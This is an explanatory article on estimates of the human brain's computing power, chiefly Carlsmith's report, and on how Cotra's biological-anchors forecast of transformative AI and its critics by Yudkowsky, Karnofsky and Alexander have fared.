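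These figures are very rough. Carlsmith points out that the figure for spiking neurons doesn't fit the method used elsewhere in the same chart, which would give 10^19 (10^15 synapses × 10 FLOPs each × 1,000 steps a second). The figures span 28 powers of ten mostly because of disagreement about which details matter, and a better count of neurons or synapses would not narrow that range.

### Carlsmith's calculation

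Carlsmith asked how much computation would let a machine do any cognitive task a human brain can do, so he could leave out any process that does not affect the signals passing between cells. He consulted more than 30 experts, and warned that the people willing to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

| Part of the calculation | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 |
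| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOPs per spike | 1 | 100 |
| **Signals at synapses (FLOP/s)** | 10^13 | 10^17 |
| **Firing decisions (FLOP/s)** | 10^13 | 10^17 |
| **Learning (FLOP/s)** | below 10^13 | 10^17 |
| **Whole brain (FLOP/s)** | 10^13 | 10^17 |

The first two lines give 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses per second. Carlsmith takes his firing rates mainly from the energy calculations. At the low end, each arrival takes one FLOP. A spike is all or nothing, so the program can add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's total without multiplying. The high end of 100 FLOPs allows for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, which Sarpeshkar estimated at 40 FLOPs, and for complications that Carlsmith may have missed.

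"Firing decisions" are the steps that lead from a neuron's inputs to its output spikes. With so few neurons compared with synapses, their cost looks negligible. But a simulated neuron may need updating every millisecond, while a synapse receives a spike once a second or less. The cost then depends on the model:

- The simplest kind of artificial unit, updated every 10 milliseconds, takes 100 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^13 for 10^11 neurons.
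- A model by Eugene Izhikevich that reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons takes 13 FLOPs per millisecond, or about 10^15 for the brain.
- The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the electric currents through the cell's membrane, takes 120 FLOPs per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17.

Carlsmith thinks the last of these is more than a machine would need to match human performance.

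Learning is one of the parts of the estimate Carlsmith is least sure of, because nobody knows what rule the brain follows. The simple rules that neuroscientists use, in which a synapse strengthens or weakens with the activity on both sides of it, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. Gradient descent, the usual way of training artificial networks, takes about twice as much computation as running the network without learning. Lennie's energy figures also suggest that learning takes a modest amount of computation, since more than half of the neocortex's energy goes on ordinary signalling. Carlsmith therefore again allows up to 100 FLOPs per spike. He adds nothing for glia, chemicals that spread widely through the tissue, or other kinds of signal. Most of these are slower than spikes or act on whole groups of cells.

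The three ranges agree, but they are not independent results. Carlsmith started from one FLOP per spike and judged that another factor of 100 would cover most of the complications he knew about. He calls his choices of "low" and "high" unprincipled, and he rounds heavily.

Carlsmith's estimate depends heavily on counting computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every step. With one-millisecond steps, that means 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, even without further detail. Carlsmith's choice is reasonable for signaling, because a synapse has nothing to pass on without a spike. It is less secure for learning, because the chemistry that changes a synapse may continue between spikes.

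There are also reasons to think the range is too high. Suppose someone who did not understand computers applied the same method to a V100, a graphics chip often used for AI when Carlsmith was writing. The chip has 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks 10^9 times per second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but the chip can do only about 10^14. The method would overestimate its computing power by a factor of 200,000, because one useful arithmetic operation takes thousands of transistors. Similarly, many noisy neurons may work together to represent a single quantity. Carlsmith finds the reasons for going below his range more convincing than those for going above it, as he writes in his shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*.

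The exact number of neurons hardly matters. Carlsmith uses 100 billion, and using 86 billion instead would lower the budget for firing decisions by 14%. With the Hodgkin-Huxley model, the budget would fall from 1.2 × 10^17 to 1.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and both round to 10^17. The budget for synapses does not change if the synapse count comes from tissue density. Even the widest range from careful counts, 65 to 120 billion neurons, changes the answer by less than a factor of two, while the calculation's low and high estimates differ by a factor of 10,000.

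### Enough, needed and equivalent

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance, given the right software, which could be very hard to create. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at less than 10%.

The second conclusion rests partly on physics. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least

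k × T × ln 2

of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second. An ordinary 8-bit FLOP turns two 8-bit numbers into one and so erases at least 8 bits. A computer with the brain's power supply and temperature could therefore do at most about 10^21 of them per second.

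This is not a strict limit on what the brain's abilities require, because a computation can in principle avoid erasing bits. But the brain shows no sign of using energy that efficiently. A single cortical spike releases 10^10 to 10^11 times kT, so it seems unlikely that the brain does a FLOP's worth of work with less than one kT.

Carlsmith explains what "enough" means by comparing the brain to an old bridge. If a bridge over a river contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough to span that river, though a better design might need far fewer. Similarly, a successful model of the brain would show that a certain amount of computation is enough, but not how much is needed. Someone who multiplies two 32-bit numbers in their head, for example, uses a great many spikes on a task that takes a computer one FLOP.

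"Equivalent" is harder to define. An estimate of the computing power equivalent to a brain needs a definition of equivalence, and most of the older estimates came without one. Similarly, no single number of bricks is equivalent to a steel bridge. The number depends on whether the brick bridge must only carry the same traffic or must also copy the steel bridge's structure, and perhaps on whether local builders must be able to build it.

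### Is a neuron worth more than one unit?

The most serious challenge to low estimates is that a single neuron may do far more than add up its inputs. Its dendrites can combine signals in complicated ways and produce their own spikes. In one set of recordings from living rats, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies.

In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues tried to measure this complexity. They took a detailed computer simulation of a large pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of the cortex, fed it random inputs, and trained artificial networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. To do this accurately, they needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. When they removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

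Carlsmith calculated that the larger network does about 10 million multiplications and as many additions per simulated millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Running one such network for each of 10^11 neurons would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of his own range.

That multiplication treats every neuron in the brain as a large cortical cell, though most are tiny granule cells in the cerebellum. Counting only the 16 billion neurons in the cortex reduces the total to 3 × 10^20.

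A second reply is that the size of the network is only an upper bound. Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network might be enough, and they required very precise predictions of both spikes and voltage. Something can also be hard to predict without being a powerful computer. A hurricane, for example, takes a supercomputer to predict but can't do the computations a supercomputer does. Beniaguev and colleagues suggested testing their view directly by teaching a living neuron to recognise handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for it.

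Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the head of Anthropic, offered a more general argument from the shape of dendrites. They branch like a tree, and signals mostly flow from the twigs towards the cell body. Each branch can add up its own inputs and transform the sum, but it can't exchange signals freely with all the others. Carlsmith gives an example with 1,000 inputs, at one FLOP per addition and 10 per transformation:

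- A neuron without dendrites adds all its inputs and transforms the sum once: 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOPs.
- A neuron with ten branches of 100 inputs each transforms ten sums, then adds and transforms the results: 10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOPs.

The branches can make the neuron much more versatile with 11% more computation. Even if there were as many transformations as inputs, the computation would rise only about elevenfold.

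The example has a weakness, which Carlsmith acknowledges. It counts computation for all 1,000 inputs at every step, whereas his main calculation counts only the inputs that receive a spike. At 1 Hz, only about one of the 1,000 receives a spike in any given millisecond. If the branches still need updating every millisecond, they account for most of the computation. A hundred branches at 10 FLOPs each would take 10^6 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. That is much more than the simplest models need, but no higher than the top of Carlsmith's range.

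Later work supports the idea that the seven-layer network was larger than necessary. In 2023 Spieler and colleagues introduced the Expressive Leaky Memory neuron, a model whose internal memories fade slowly, as some processes in a real neuron do. It matched the same simulated cell with fewer than 10,000 trained parameters, while the earlier network needed millions. If each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, the model needs about 2 × 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, a thousandth of the earlier figure. For the 16 billion cortical neurons, this comes to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, just above Carlsmith's range. However, both models imitate a simulation, and nobody can yet record all of a real neuron's inputs at once to check how accurate that simulation is.

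Some neuroscientists still think that figures like these leave out most of what a neuron does. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, argue that artificial networks oversimplify how single cells process information, and that the basic unit of computation may be smaller than the neuron, perhaps a dendrite or even an ion channel. They cite an estimate that mimicking the human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. That estimate draws on the energy use of the Blue Brain Project, which set out to simulate a mouse brain in realistic biological detail, so it applies to copying the brain's mechanisms on today's machines. A system that only has to match the brain's abilities could use far less energy.

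## How have forecasts based on brain size fared?

Moravec and Kurzweil turned estimates of the brain's computing power into dates for AI that matches the brain by asking when computers would reach that speed. Later forecasters also asked how large a network would have to be and how much computation its training would take, so they had to decide what part of a network corresponds to a synapse.

### Synapses and parameters

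People usually compare a synapse to a parameter, because a parameter does roughly the job of a synapse's strength. On this analogy, a network the size of a human brain would have about 10^14 parameters. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has 10^12, or one for every 100 synapses in the brain. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters. The best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest AI systems, which now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

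Synapses and parameters are only loosely analogous, and one difference is how much each can store. In 2015 Bartol and colleagues found that synapses in a rat's hippocampus come in about 26 distinguishable sizes, enough for 4.7 bits each. Engineers usually store a parameter in 4 to 16 bits, but Allen-Zhu and Li estimated in 2024 that language models hold only about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. These figures measure different things, but neither is evidence that a synapse is equivalent to 100 parameters.

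The reuse of parameters probably matters more. The brain cannot copy a synapse's strength to another place, so it needs separate synapses to detect an edge in each part of the visual field. An image-recognition network can apply one small set of parameters at every position. A language model also applies the same parameters to every token (a word or piece of a word). A network may therefore need far fewer parameters than a brain needs synapses to do the same job.

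Many networks also leave most of their parameters idle at any moment. Kimi K2 is a mixture of experts, a network divided into parts, only a few of which process each token. It uses about 32 billion parameters per token, or 3% of the total. Two networks with the same number of parameters can therefore differ greatly in how much they compute.

### Cotra's model

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Ajeya Cotra, 2020) is the most detailed forecast of this kind. Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, which she defined as AI with an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution. She based her estimates on biological anchors, which are quantities measured or estimated in living things.

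Cotra starts from Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. She expects human designs to be somewhat less efficient than the brain, so she multiplies this by ten and gets 10^16 FLOP/s for her model. Common networks do 1 to 100 FLOPs per parameter each time they process an input. She thinks processing 0.1 to 10 inputs a second would keep up with a person, since synapses receive 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, people speak about 2.5 words a second, and fast reactions take a tenth of a second. These figures allow 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. Cotra settles on 3 × 10^14, which she describes as slightly below the number of synapses in the brain. Density measurements support a synapse count of 1 to 2 × 10^14, which is slightly below her figure.

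The computation needed for training is then

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α,

where F is the FLOP per second of the model's experience, H is the horizon length in seconds, P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of examples the model needs. Cotra estimated K at about 1,700 and α at about 0.8 from existing networks. Horizon length is how much experience a system needs before it learns whether it did well. A model that predicts the next word finds out almost at once, while one that learns to run a company might have to wait a year, and every example would then take a year's worth of running the model.

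Her own example is a model that learns new video games as fast as a person does. She supposes it needs 3 × 10^9 parameters, 10^11 FLOP/s and a horizon of one hour. The formula gives 6.5 × 10^10 examples of 3,600 seconds each. Training would therefore take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost around $200 million in 2020.

A larger model takes more computation to run and also needs more training examples. If the brain's computing power were ten times greater, training would take about 60 times as much computation (10^1.8). Horizon length matters even more. Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from a second to several years was plausible. She therefore split the brain-sized network into three anchors and added three others.

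| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain from birth to age 32, scaled up | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, about 32 seconds per example | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, years per example | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, about 9 hours per example | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
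| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, about a year per example | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | | | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, to 10^27, partly because neural networks need far more data to learn than people do. The language model GPT-3, for example, trained on 300 billion tokens, about 3,000 years of reading. She then raised the median to 10^28 because companies could already afford the lowest amounts of compute and had not produced transformative AI.

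The genome anchor assumes that evolution searched through genomes of about 750 megabytes, which contain the instructions for growing brains, rather than through possible brains directly. Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly design a network that compact. The weights she gave the anchors are her personal judgement, and she expected other people's to differ.

The evolution anchor multiplies the number of animals alive at any time by the computation in each nervous system and by the time since neurons appeared:

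10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP.

The first two numbers both come from nematodes, which are tiny worms. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, but nematodes are so numerous that together they perform about 10^25 FLOP/s. Seven billion human brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform slightly less, 7 × 10^24, and humans did not exist for nearly all of the period.

Some accounts give this anchor as 10^45 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, attribute that number to Ege Erdil, who calculated how much computation the sunlight reaching the Earth could have powered at the physical limit of efficiency. Using the efficiency of real brains and bodies instead, they get 2 × 10^40 to 6 × 10^40 FLOP, close to Cotra's figure. Her figure leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world in which the animals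 evolved. Estimates of that computation range from a negligible addition to 10^60 FLOP to simulate the whole Earth down to its molecules.

Cotra combined the anchors with forecasts of computing prices, spending and algorithmic progress (the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance). The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *Biological Anchors* (2022) that this gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

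### A test on bees

Researchers can use small brains to check whether brains and networks get similar abilities from similar amounts of computation. In 2021 an intern at Open Philanthropy compared bees with machine-learning models on learning to sort images from a few examples. The models matched the bees with about a thousandth of the computation. If the same ratio held for people, models would need less computation than the human brain, whereas Cotra allowed for them needing ten times more because of inefficient design. But the ratio probably overstates the models' efficiency, because they only sorted images, while a bee's brain also has to control flight, navigate and find food.

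Cotra's framework implied that the models of 2020 should be somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, which did not seem obviously wrong to her. By the figure she uses, a mouse has about 10^12 synapses, which matches the number of parameters in Kimi K2. It is hard to name a single scale of ability on which the two would be equal, since Kimi K2 can write programs and a mouse can find food and avoid predators.

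### Yudkowsky's critique and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejects the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imagined dialogue with forecasters from 1988 onwards. Moravec expected strong AI around 2010, when supercomputers would reach his 10^13 operations per second. Supercomputers reached that speed in time, but strong AI did not appear. Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's 2 × 10^16 operations per second in 2023. A graphics card at about that price managed fewer than 10^14 standard 32-bit operations per second that year, so his hardware forecast was too high by a factor of at least 200.

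Yudkowsky thinks these forecasts failed because the computation needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability in all areas, depends on how much people know about building it. Forecasters can plot the growth of computing power but not of knowledge, and they don't know how much computation AGI would take at any given level of knowledge. The brain is one data point about how much computation evolution needed, and evolution's methods were very unlike ours.

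He argues nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when we can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts, because brains and machines use energy too differently for the comparison to help. He thinks the same is true of computation. The parallel is slightly overstated, because more training computation has reliably improved the performance of artificial networks, and nothing similar is true of watts. However, we cannot tell from that relationship where a brain would fall on the same scale.

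Cotra's model accounts for growing knowledge by assuming that the computation required halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky replies that at this rate, AI methods would have become only about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Researchers should have been able to match any AI system of 2021 using the methods of 2006 and 50 times the computation. But in 2006 they could barely train networks with more than a few layers, and extra computation would not have fixed that. This seems to me his best argument, because it shows that a steady rate of efficiency gains can leave out changes in what is possible at all.

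David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter on Alexander's blog, later found a similar weakness in Cotra's allowance for inefficient design. She had based it partly on comparing inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. According to *Open Thread 422* (2026), Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, regardless of progress in machine learning.

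Yudkowsky first argues that estimates like Cotra's are predictable overestimates, because someone will find a cheaper method before the expensive one becomes affordable. His imagined opponent objects that, by this reasoning, Moravec's date should have been too late, but it was too early. Yudkowsky concedes this and instead claims that the biological estimate provides very little information about dates, though he separately believes that Cotra's are too late. He also notes that her median is about 30 years ahead, which matches Platt's law, an old joke that AI forecasts are always 30 years ahead.

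Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, answers in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the report does not assume AI will come from the methods of 2020. He treats its estimate as a soft upper bound, because once people can afford the expensive route, they will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one. He makes the same case in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Against Platt's law, he notes that his own median was 40 years away and that some people who had read the report expected transformative AI within 15 years. He also finds Moravec's forecast impressive. It was some 40 to 50 years too early by Karnofsky's median of about 2060, but he thinks it still beats the common intuition that such AI is nowhere close and can be ignored.

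An upper bound is easier to defend than a date because an early arrival would not contradict it. But Cotra thought it most reasonable to read her probabilities as a rough central estimate, and Karnofsky quotes the passage where she says so. He is therefore defending a weaker claim than the one that made the report famous.

### The record since 2020

Most forecasts now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, according to Alexander (2026) in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He credits Cotra with foreseeing that progress would come mainly from more computation, and with forecasting spending and prices roughly correctly. He thinks her main mistake was assuming algorithmic progress of about 30% a year, when the actual rate was about 200%.

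Cotra took her figure mainly from a study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown. They found that matching a 2012 network called AlexNet took 44 times less computation by 2019, an improvement of about 70% a year. She assumed a slower rate because researchers can aim directly at an image-recognition test but not at transformative AI. Later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised the model for giving such inputs single fixed values, which made its range of dates too narrow.

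In a rough calculation, the forecast date depends heavily on the growth rate. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10^34 FLOP. If effective computation, which combines physical computation with algorithmic progress, grew 2.5-fold each year, it would reach the anchor in 2049. If it grew 10.7-fold each year, the rate Alexander reports for recent years, it would reach the anchor in 2031. At the faster rate, even a hundredfold error in the anchor would move the date by only two years.

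Alexander's figures come from John Crox's 2025 analysis of Tom Davidson's later model, which builds on Cotra's. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6-fold growth a year and that the actual figure was 10.7. But he also gives 3.6 as the measured growth in physical computation alone, so he may have mixed up two numbers. Crox compares actual growth of about 12-fold with 2.5-fold in Davidson's model, a larger miss than the one Alexander reports.

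Alexander also attributes too much of the error to the growth rate. He says that the corrected growth figures bring Davidson's date for AGI forward to 2030, but in Crox's analysis they move it only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change comes from cutting the computation required for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, because Crox judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research. That judgement is debatable, but it bases the requirement on evidence from AI instead of on the brain. If it is right, the original requirement was 5,000 times too high and contributed about as much to the error as underestimating growth did.

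Alexander argues that the choice of anchors hardly matters, because the highest and lowest cancel out and the medium-horizon anchor alone gives nearly the same date. His critics reply that this is no reason to trust the average. They see reason to doubt the method's other estimates too, because it gives a tenth of the weight to a sum over nematodes, which seem to have little to do with how human intelligence evolved.

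They also dispute his claim that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky expected has taken place. Around 2024, companies began to train models to reason at length before answering, which improves answers by using more computation when the model runs. According to one estimate, GPT-5 took less than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, while earlier generations had each taken about 100 times as much as the one before. Alexander regards this as a kink in the trend, too small to explain the error. Either way, training computation, which all six anchors estimate, has become a less complete measure of what a system can do.

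Yudkowsky was right that the 2050s looked too late, though some of his technical guesses were poor. He suspected that GPT-style networks would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. He also said that mixture of experts could upset Cotra's calculation if it worked, but he did not expect it to go anywhere. Kimi K2 and many other leading models now use it. Cotra moved her median for transformative AI to 2040 in 2022, and Alexander thinks she probably expects it even sooner now.
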